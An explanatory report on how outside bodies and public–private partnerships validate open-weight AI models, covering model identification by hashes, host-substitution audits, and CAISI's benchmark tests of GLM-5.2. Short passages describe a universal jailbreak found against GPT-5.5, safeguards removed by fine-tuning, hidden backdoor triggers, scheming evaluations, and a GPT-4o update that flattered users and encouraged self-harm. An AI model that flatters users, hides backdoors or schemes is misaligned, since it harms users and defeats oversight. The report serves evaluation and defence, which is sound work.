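# Third-party validation of open-source AI models through public–private partnerships: what can be verified about safety and reliability

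## Open models, outside testers and the claims they check

An open AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change. In third-party validation, a body that neither built nor sells such a model tests a claim about it, such as that it cannot plan a network intrusion or that it summarises medical notes accurately. Validation is a public–private partnership when a government body and private organisations share the work of setting the tests, running them, paying for them or deciding what follows from the results.

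Two government centres do much of the public testing. The US centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, when the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The British centre is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It has almost six times CAISI's funding, and neither centre has direct regulatory power, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

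### Weights, models and systems

A language model calculates an output from an input, such as a question, using numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on open models that the weights encode what the model has learned, although the training data and the model's design also affect how well it performs. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists leading open models of October 2026 with between 320 billion and 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest takes up 5.6 terabytes.

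People often call any downloadable model "open source", which obscures differences that matter to testers. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers agreed on four non-binding labels (G7, 2026). "Open Source AI with Open Data" comes with the weights, the code to run the model, the training code and all the training data, under a licence that doesn't restrict use. "Open Source AI" lets developers withhold data they legally or technically cannot share, if they describe it in detail. "Open Weights AI" covers only the weights and the code to run them. "Weights Available AI" covers the same files under a licence that restricts use, such as by country or purpose. The Open Source Initiative notes that the ministers' criteria broadly follow its own definition of open-source AI but allow fewer exceptions for withheld data.

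The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis records that the weights are on two public hosting sites under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The chip maker NVIDIA lists the size and collection of the training data as "Undisclosed" in its description of the model, so GLM-5.2, like most prominent open models, is open-weight but not open-source in the strict sense. A tester can put any question to it but cannot look up whether the question was in the training data, or rebuild the model to check how it was made.

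A model is also only one part of what a user normally meets. The G7 glossary separates the model, the component that produces results, from the system around it. A model-level safeguard is trained into the weights, such as a learned tendency to refuse requests for nerve-agent instructions. A system-level safeguard sits outside the model, such as a filter that reads requests and answers or monitoring that closes suspicious accounts. The developer of a closed model controls both. With an open-weight model, whoever runs it decides whether to use a filter, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external tools as trivial to disable. Model-level safeguards come with the downloaded weights, but further training can remove them. A test of Z.ai's own chat service, including its filters, would therefore reveal little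 about a copy of GLM-5.2 running on someone else's server.

### What public weights give a tester and what they take away

The most obvious advantage of open models is that outsiders can test them without the developer's agreement. CAISI finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release, and the licence meant that it needed no contract with Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released in February. UK AISI reached the same result using 70 narrow cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On a longer exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, UK AISI ranked GLM-5.2 lower, about level with the older Opus 4.5. The two centres have agreed to share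 research and testing, so their results are not fully independent. But any laboratory with enough hardware can rerun such tests on the same model files and publish a disagreement.

Public weights also let testers read the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer, and change the weights to see what happens. Evaluators sometimes want a version of a model with less safety training, to measure what it could do if it stopped refusing requests. Only the developer can supply that version of a closed model, but testers can make it themselves when the weights are public.

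Testers of a downloaded model also don't have to trust that the developer gave them the same version it later sold, because the files they test are the product. Testers of a closed model may not get to check the final version. In April 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that defeats the safeguards across many requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and declared the problem solved, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Until an open model's files are released, outsiders depend on the developer for access much as they do with a closed model. This was the case when Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking firm, scored Mistral's Large 4 in October 2026, while Mistral was still promising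 the weights for the end of the month.

However, no test result can reverse the loss of control that comes with releasing a model's weights. As NTIA set out, once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot withdraw them or monitor and moderate their use. Mistral released an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7b, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, outside evaluators noticed, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

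Copies of an open model persist after release, and the timing of outside tests makes this problem worse. NTIA pointed out that most research on the abilities of open models uses models already released, so evidence that would have justified holding one back may arrive too late. An outside body that starts work on publication day can still warn users, advise buyers and inform the next release, but it cannot stop the current one. UK AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also lists benefits, including that users can rely on a model that no provider can alter or shut down. *Openness Made All of This Possible*, which the Open Source Initiative wrote in July 2026 to oppose proposed US restrictions on Chinese open models, argues that a ban would leave the models in circulation and deprive American evaluators of visibility into them. The Initiative advocates openness,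 and its argument does not address the problem that released models cannot be recalled.

### The partnership proposal and the work of outside assessors

The proposal to validate open models through public–private partnerships comes from *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* (Wong, 2025), a policy study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government. Wong recommended that Congress fund partnerships among companies, agencies and universities to develop methods of checking whether open-source models are safe, transparent and reliable. Congress might also offer tax incentives to start-ups that specialise in validation. In a companion recommendation, Wong proposed voluntary guidelines and expressly avoided a formal approval process.

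She based her recommendation on the cybersecurity work of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. The R Street Institute study cites a DARPA competition in automated code review that awarded $14 million to its semifinal winners in 2024. That approach suits only part of the task. When a tool finds a flaw in a program, it can point to the faulty line, and a programmer can repair it and test the repair. A harmful tendency in an AI model may be spread over billions of weights, which can't be read line by line like code. The recommendation, which takes up a single paragraph, also doesn't specify what a partnership would have to show before calling a model safe.

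Parts of a public–private partnership for validating open models already exist. NIST reports that CAISI has signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the standard contract between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner, with the non-profit OpenMined. The NIST AI Consortium, a forum for companies, universities and others to work on measurement, had about 280 members when it relaunched, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that it had published no record of its meetings or accomplishments. A government centre that downloads a model and tests it alone provides third-party validation, but not through a partnership.

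The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of work that outside assessors do. The Forum, an association of AI developers, wrote it with the developers' own testing programmes in mind.

Confirmation means rerunning the developer's evaluation, reviewing its method or checking whether its conclusion follows from the results. If a developer reports that its model cannot supply the step that experts consider the hardest in making a biological weapon, an assessor would check whether the laboratory questions in the test concern that step and are hard enough. Open weights alone are not enough to replicate an evaluation, because the assessor also needs the developer's exact prompts and scoring rules, which are not in the download.

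The Frontier Model Forum uses "robustness" to mean testing by other methods. Its examples are the evaluation groups METR, which has its own tasks for measuring autonomous AI research, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming. This kind of outside testing suits open models because it needs little from the developer beyond the model files. One example is CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek presented as roughly on a par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI placed it closer to GPT-5, about eight months behind the leading US models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted this result with a private index on which the gap between the US and China had stayed fairly constant, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Such disagreements are hard to settle because, as the Forum concedes, there are no technical standards for these evaluations.

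Assessors can also add to a developer's own testing capacity. For example, biosecurity specialists can help design tests for risks that the developer's staff would not recognise. This is useful and improves the developer's internal tests, but someone else still has to check the claims the developer bases on them.

### Five claims inside "safe and reliable"

No test can show that a model is safe and reliable in general. "Safe and reliable" covers at least five narrower claims. A test proves one of these claims if the result leaves no practical possibility that the claim is false. It supports a claim statistically if the result makes the claim probable within a margin of error the tester can calculate. It refutes a claim if the result contradicts it.

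Statistical support is the kind readers most often mistake for proof. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 300 requests drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of 300 clean answers is (1 − *p*)^300, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is under 1%. In general, the limit is about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials. The limit never reaches zero, and it applies only to requests like those in the sample, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses requests deliberately.

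| Claim | Can a test prove it? | Can a test support it statistically? | Can a test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the model named | Yes, if the tester has the files | Yes, if the tester can only send queries | Yes |
| As released, it can do X | Yes, by a checked success | Yes, for how often it succeeds | No; a better method may succeed |
| As released, it cannot do X | No | Only for the methods tried | Yes, by one success |
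| It stays within bounds after modification | No | Only for the modifications tried | Yes, by one breach |
| It contains nothing hidden | No | Only for the kinds of behaviour searched for | Yes, by one discovery |
| It works dependably in a given use | No | Yes, for that use | Yes |

Testers can prove a model's identity because it depends on the model's files, not its behaviour. A tester computes a file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any part of the file changes, and compares it with the developer's published hash. When the model runs on someone else's machine, the tester has no file to hash and must infer the model's identity from its answers.

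The claim about ability takes up two rows because "can" and "cannot" need different evidence. One success shows that the model can do the task, provided the tester has ruled out a memorised answer. A failure may mean only that the tester gave poor instructions or too few attempts. UK AISI said that its cyber results might slightly understate the abilities of the open models, which it had not tuned for the tests, and that a failure in the network simulation could reflect weak long-range planning as easily as weak hacking skill. Such a score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among common flaws in safety arguments, and reporting the score as an upper limit makes that error.

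Modification makes a claim harder to check, because the claim then covers every altered copy that anyone might make. Casper and colleagues explain that nobody can test them all, since even ordinary further training varies in data, length, learning rate and algorithm, and users can also merge models, prune them or store them at lower precision. A tester can report only whether certain modifications, made with given resources, broke the limits. Few developers do even that much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models against four evaluation practices suited to open release, and found that developers had followed all four for only one family and none for most.

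Sampling a model's answers is almost no help in finding hidden behaviour. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody planted to appear only on a particular trigger, which they will have chosen because ordinary tests do not contain it. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^25 possible triggers of just five fragments, so a million clean answers are almost no evidence that the model has no backdoor. Looking inside the model narrows the search without completing it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page nevertheless lists evaluating adversaries' systems for possible backdoors among the US government centre's tasks. Unless the centre finds a backdoor, it cannot settle whether a system has one and can report only where it looked.

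Statistics work best for measuring dependability in a given use, because a hospital or a bank can collect a sample of its own cases and count the errors. The resulting error rate applies only to that use. In its description of GLM-5.2, NVIDIA tells anyone building the model into a system to test it again with data from their own application. The same applies when the operator changes the instructions, the filters or the surrounding software, even if the weights stay the same.

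## Identifying the model that was tested

A test result applies to one set of weight files run in one way. A name such as "GLM-5.2" doesn't identify the files or the setup, because the model is available at more than one numerical precision and anyone can run it with their own software, prompts and settings. Unless the tester records these details, a buyer can't check whether the model on offer is the one that passed.

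### Hashes and signatures

The record starts with a cryptographic hash of every weight file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) relies on two properties of such functions: pre-image resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly construct a file to fit a given hash, and collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. Without collision resistance, a dishonest developer could prepare a harmless model and a dangerous one that share a hash, send the harmless one to testers and publish the other. Testers should also hash the small files that come with the weights, since these often contain settings that affect the model's answers.

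Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but not who made them. An intruder who replaces a model on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature guards against this. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key and the file's hash to produce a signature, which anyone can check against the file with the public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly that file. This check is only as trustworthy as the way the checker obtained the public key, and it doesn't show that the model is safe. Testers can also sign reports that include the model's hashes, so that nobody can pass off a report on one model as a report on another.

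### Precision, software and settings

A hash identifies the stored file, but a computer may not use the weights exactly as stored. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer possible values. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Quantised models need less memory and cost less to run, but the rounding changes the calculations slightly and sometimes changes the answer. A quantised copy published as a separate download has its own hashes. Other software rounds the weights while loading them, which leaves the file's hash unchanged, so the tester also has to record the precision used in the calculation.

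The inference engine, the software that loads the weights and generates text, can matter more than the precision. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five open models on five engines and a reference program, with the same weights, prompts, settings and hardware. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with the engine Ollama. Much of the gap came from two hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to each prompt, and it penalised repeated words, which harmed the model's step-by-step working. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7.

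Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected such defaults, because engines round and add numbers in different orders. A tiny difference can change one word and everything after it. The same small model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. The ranking of models usually survived a change of engine, so the problem is most serious when two models have similar scores or a score is near a pass mark. Pape and colleagues tested models of up to 30 billion weights, far smaller than the leading open models.

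The record should also include the hardware, for the same reason. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a model's answers can change with the number and type of graphics processors (GPUs) and with how many requests the computer processes at once.

The remaining items are the prompt template, the system prompt and the sampling settings. The prompt template wraps each question in the markers the model saw in training. The system prompt is a standing instruction the operator places before the user's question. Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less probable next word. Researchers often omit such details. Among 2,257 conference papers that ran open models locally but provided no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the engine.

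### CAISI's set-up for GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's interface or another host. It warned that tests run through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. It chose the 8-bit version (FP8) over the 16-bit one because Z.ai appeared to serve FP8 to customers. Its report includes most, but not all, of the details a tester should record.

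| Item | What CAISI reported for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Weight files | Downloaded from Hugging Face; no hashes or revision number |
| Precision | FP8 |
| Inference engine | Not named |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H200, B200 and B300 GPUs |
| Prompt template | Not described |
| System prompt | As recommended by the developer |
| Sampling settings | As recommended by the developer; values not printed |
| Extra prompt for mathematics | Printed in full |
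| Agent software and budget | Named, with token limits for most tests |

Such details can change a model's score. The mathematics prompt, which Z.ai supplied, asked the model for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, the mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower. The four rival models that CAISI compared with GLM-5.2 on these tests all scored within three points of it, so leaving out the prompt would have changed the result more than switching models did.

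CAISI reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published, on the science test GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026, to rule out configuration errors and check that quantisation had not made the model significantly worse. Any tester of an open model can and should make this comparison, but it catches only large errors. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and CAISI reported a standard error of two points for its score, so a one-point loss would not be detectable. Both tests require short answers, so they reveal little about faults in tool use.

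vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one such fault, which an engineer encountered when running the open model Kimi K2 on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a widely used engine. Tool use was broken on vLLM's default settings, although the model had made 1,286 requests to outside tools without a formatting error on its developer's own service. Others could reproduce the fault because the engineer had recorded both the model revision and the engine version.

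### Checking what a host serves

Many buyers have no files to hash because they send questions to a hosting company and get text back. Hosts also have a financial reason to substitute a smaller or quantised version, because large models are expensive to serve, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5 but returned answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

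To check whether a model is the one that was tested, a buyer has to compare many answers statistically, because the same model often answers the same question differently. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments in which hosted models repeated their own outputs only 22.1% of the time, even with settings meant to remove randomness, while models on the researchers' own machines did so 95.6% of the time.

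Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test that needs only text. The buyer sends a set of prompts several times to the host and several times to a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the buyer counts the positions at which both have the same token, or word fragment. If *S* is the average count, the distance between host and reference is

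*D* = *S*(host, host) + *S*(reference, reference) − 2 × *S*(host, reference).

When both are the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the two groups as within them, and *D* is close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the buyer repeatedly shuffles the answers between the groups and counts how often the shuffled data give a distance as large. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected quantisation or watermarking 77% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, the separate services through which hosts offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. They found that eleven differed from Meta's published weights.

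A difference does not prove cheating, since an honest host may choose another temperature or add its own system prompt. A host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model may also be hard to detect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and uses it to score how improbable each of the host's answers is, compared with a typical answer from that model. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of honest differences in settings. Answers from another model tend to remain improbable at any temperature. The auditor counts the answers that score more than three standard deviations above expectation and flags the host if there are more of them than honest configurations produce. In one set-up, this meant more than seven in 200.

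An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of GPU time. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. It failed completely in one setting, which had long answers and used the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, as the substitute. Endpoints using 4-bit weights nearly always passed when answers were short. A pass is therefore weak evidence about the precision of the weights, and buyers should ask the host to state that precision in the contract.

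In the same work, published in October 2026, Mei and colleagues examined 37 endpoints for two open models and found that ten departed markedly from plain service in at least one way. Eight used 4-bit weights, six ignored the requested temperature and two added their own system prompts. They counted another 26 as plain, relying partly on the hosts' own descriptions, but eight of those endpoints did not state their precision. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and found a gap of 12.5 points between the best and worst scores on a mathematics competition, which it attributed to 8-bit versions sold as "Turbo". CAISI's finding that 8-bit weights did little harm to GLM-5.2 may therefore not hold for other models.

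Some developers now publish tests for hosts. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, began doing so after users reported odd benchmark scores. Wrong sampling settings caused many of these, but Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also describes "widespread" differences between other hosts and the official service. Moonshot's tool first confirms that the host enforces the right settings, then tests image reading, long answers, tool use and programming. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. An earlier version, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, replays fixed prompts and compares the host's tool requests with the developer's. These checks find faults that matter to users, but they treat the developer's own paid service as the standard. A dishonest host could also recognise the published prompts and send only those to the real model.

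Buyers can make such evasion harder by mixing test prompts into ordinary traffic and repeating the check at irregular intervals. They should also name a single host. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie) found that choosing an open model and setting the temperature to zero did not make results reproducible when a service passed requests to different hosts.

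### Attestable Audits

Statistical checks estimate which model a host is running, while "Attestable Audits" by Schnabl and colleagues describes a way to prove it with a secure processor. The processor runs programs in an enclave, an encrypted area of memory that the computer's owner cannot read or alter.

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The processor signs a statement containing a measurement of that software and the public part of the key.
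2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only the enclave can open them.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, calculates the hashes and runs the test in an isolated compartment, so that neither party's code can interfere with the record.
4. The processor signs a second statement, which binds the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
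5. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.

A host can later load the model into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and does not run the model if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it. An open model's weights don't need to be hidden, so the main benefits are keeping the test questions secret and proving to a hosting company's customers which model they are using.

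Everyone involved must trust the maker of the secure hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves of several designs, and anyone who obtained the maker's signing key could forge results. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, though secret questions might leak from each additional system. The signed statement also proves only that a particular test produced a particular score, not that the test was a good one.

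The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. It was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU and about 110 times slower. The paper's summary gives the cost ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. The researchers expect GPUs with secure enclaves to cut the overhead to about five times, but they had not built such a version. In 2025 these enclaves could not span several GPUs, and the leading open models are too large for a single GPU.

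### Changes that call for a new test

A finding no longer covers a model once someone changes any item in the record that could affect the result. Quantisation is the easiest change to overlook because the model's name often stays the same. Casper and colleagues list quantisation and merging among the changes known to weaken a model's safety. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, and good results for each original model don't establish how the merged model will perform.

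Fine-tuning can remove safeguards even when the new training data are harmless, and its effects spread beyond the subject of the training. Gao and colleagues briefly trained a Llama model on computer code and could usually detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia passages. A company that fine-tunes a model on its invoices therefore can't limit retesting to invoices.

Adding tools to a model doesn't change its weights or their hashes, but it can change what the model is able to do. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment with a model trained on data from which information about biological threats had been removed. The model could still answer questions on the subject when given a textbook or paper containing the answer, and a web-search tool could supply one. A finding that such a model lacks dangerous knowledge therefore no longer applies once an operator connects it to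 a search engine. Hosted models need retesting on a schedule because the host can change them without telling anyone.

A finding that an open model is dangerous stays valid longer than a finding that it is safe. If a tester shows that the original weights can help with an attack, the threat remains even if someone releases a safer derivative, because attackers can keep using the original.

### Tracing derivatives and responding to faults

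Hashes can't link a derivative to its parent, because any change to the weights produces an unrelated hash. Developers can instead put a watermark into the model, either a rare behaviour that reveals its origin or a faint pattern in the weights. A watermark added only during text generation doesn't help, because the user can switch it off. Casper and colleagues report that even current watermarks built into the weights may become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning, which deletes some of the weights.

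Heritage inference needs no preparation by the developer. Researchers compare the weights of two models and test statistically whether they could have come from separate training runs. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but mapping all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods are also less reliable for merged models, which have several parents, for models trained to imitate another model's answers, and for models whose origin someone has disguised. Heritage inference can therefore help an investigator who suspects a particular parent, but it can't produce a complete list of derivatives.

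Identifying the tested model matters most when someone finds a serious fault in a released model, because nobody can recall the copies. The tester can withdraw or correct its own report and publish a warning that gives the hashes of the affected files and the settings that produce the fault. It can also ask hosting companies to stop serving the model and download sites to remove it or attach a warning. Casper and colleagues note that ending these services can make a model much less accessible, though sites already struggle to find models that break their rules. The developer can release a corrected version with new hashes, and the tester can check the most popular derivatives for the same fault.

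The tester must also decide how much to reveal. With ordinary software, researchers often keep the details of a flaw private until most users have installed a fix. Copies of an open model don't update themselves, so most may never be fixed, and detailed instructions for exploiting the flaw would remain useful to attackers. But owners need enough information to test their own copies. One solution is to publish the hashes and a general description of the flaw, and give the method of exploiting it only to the developer, the main hosts and other testers. Testers should take legal advice before they start, because some major developers of open models offer no legal protection for good-faith safety research, and some have terms that restrict it.

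## Testing the model as released

Once CAISI had GLM-5.2 running on its own servers, it chose benchmarks, set a budget for each attempt, combined the scores and compared them with those of other models. It then tested what GLM-5.2 would refuse to do and whether planted text could take control of it. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, refusals or hijacking.

### Choosing the benchmarks

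A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. CAISI used nine benchmarks to measure GLM-5.2's abilities. The table gives its percentage scores alongside those of two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 41 | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
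| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 285 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite command-line tools in another programming language | Not stated | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in open-source software | 489 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | Not stated | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 198 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
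| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 30 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve school competition mathematics | 55 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 58 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

The mathematics tests had become too easy to separate these models. On PUMaC, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 differed by 1.8 points, or one problem out of 55. A tester who used only mathematics and GPQA-Diamond would have rated the two models equal, because the difference appears only on the cyber and software tests. A benchmark is most useful when the models being compared solve some of its tasks and fail others.

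In ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the model receives a vulnerable version of the JavaScript engine and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It can capture up to 16 flags per flaw, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2's 21.4% is the share of flags it captured and doesn't mean that it broke into a fifth of the targets. Kimi K3 later scored higher without once reaching the most serious outcome.

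### Elicitation

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's best performance. For the agent tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, CAISI ran every model in the same program, the ReAct agent from UK AISI's Inspect software. In this program, the model repeatedly reasons about the task, calls a tool such as a command line, reads the output and chooses its next step.

CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens the model writes count in full, new input counts at 23% and total input at 2%. The weighting is needed because an agent rereads its growing record at every step. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 500,000 are new, would use 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens. The limit on ExploitBench was 300 messages per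 task.

For these tests, CAISI obtained versions of the closed models with their external filters switched off, so that refusals would not hide their abilities. It did not remove the safeguards trained into any model's weights, including GLM-5.2's.

Giving every model the same program and budget makes the comparison fair but doesn't show the most that each can do. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by UK AISI researchers, notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would raise it, or by how much. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because prompts, agent software and budgets differ. A developer's higher score on that test may therefore be honest.

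One remedy is to plot progress against tokens used, as UK AISI did for its simulated network attack, allowing each run up to 100 million tokens. If the line is still rising at the limit, a higher limit would probably give a higher score. If the model has been stuck at the same step for most of the run, more tokens are less likely to help.

### The capability scale

CAISI combines the benchmark results into one number with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to grade exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

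*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

In this method, a model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which for GLM-5.2 covered 15 benchmarks and 35 models. Because the method estimates the difficulty of each task, it can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

CAISI scales the result so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 50% chance has odds of 1, and a model 400 points higher has odds of 10, or a 91% chance. The same increase would raise a 10% chance to about 53%, and a 90% chance to about 99%. For a gap of *D* points, the odds differ by a factor of 10^(*D*/400).

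CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each with a margin of about 28 points either way. These scores predict that on a task DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

The statistical model behind the scale assumes that a single ability explains success on every task. An AI model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can therefore get a similar score to one that is fair at both, which is misleading for anyone interested in only one of those skills. CAISI chose this version because it was simple and predicted results well, and CAISI also fits a separate scale for cyber tasks.

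CAISI expresses a gap in months by finding the American model with a similar score and comparing release dates. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts it about six months behind. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which puts it about four months behind. A gap in months is easy to grasp but is a poor measure of the gap in ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was only two months newer than Opus 4.6 but scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, well over twice GLM-5.2's score.

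### Contamination and unpublished tests

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-Bench Verified is exposed to it because its tasks are real bugs from 12 well-known projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the fixes are also public. As a precaution, CAISI created PortBench, writing the tasks itself and keeping them unreleased. It scores each rewritten program with tests that the model can't see.

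Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that on PortBench it was well below even the older Opus 4.6. The gap to Opus 4.8 also looks wider on the unpublished test, at 19.0 points compared with 11.8 on SWE-Bench Verified. The figures don't support attributing the extra seven points to contamination.

A percentage point represents a larger improvement near the top of the range than in the middle. Raising a score from 75% to 87% halves the failures, while raising one from 42% to 61% removes only a third of them. CAISI's scale corrects for this. The table converts the gaps between GLM-5.2 and three closed models into points on that scale, treating each score as a probability of success. The conversion is approximate because PortBench gives partial credit.

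| Model compared with GLM-5.2 | SWE-Bench Verified, gap in % points | PortBench, gap in % points | SWE-Bench Verified, gap on the scale | PortBench, gap on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 138 | 134 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7 | 36.3 | 58 | 278 |
| Mythos Preview | 14.3 | 38.4 | 180 | 300 |

Measured this way, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by almost the same amount on both tests. Even in raw percentages, the two gaps differ by only 7.2 points, with a standard error of about 6.5 if the errors are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

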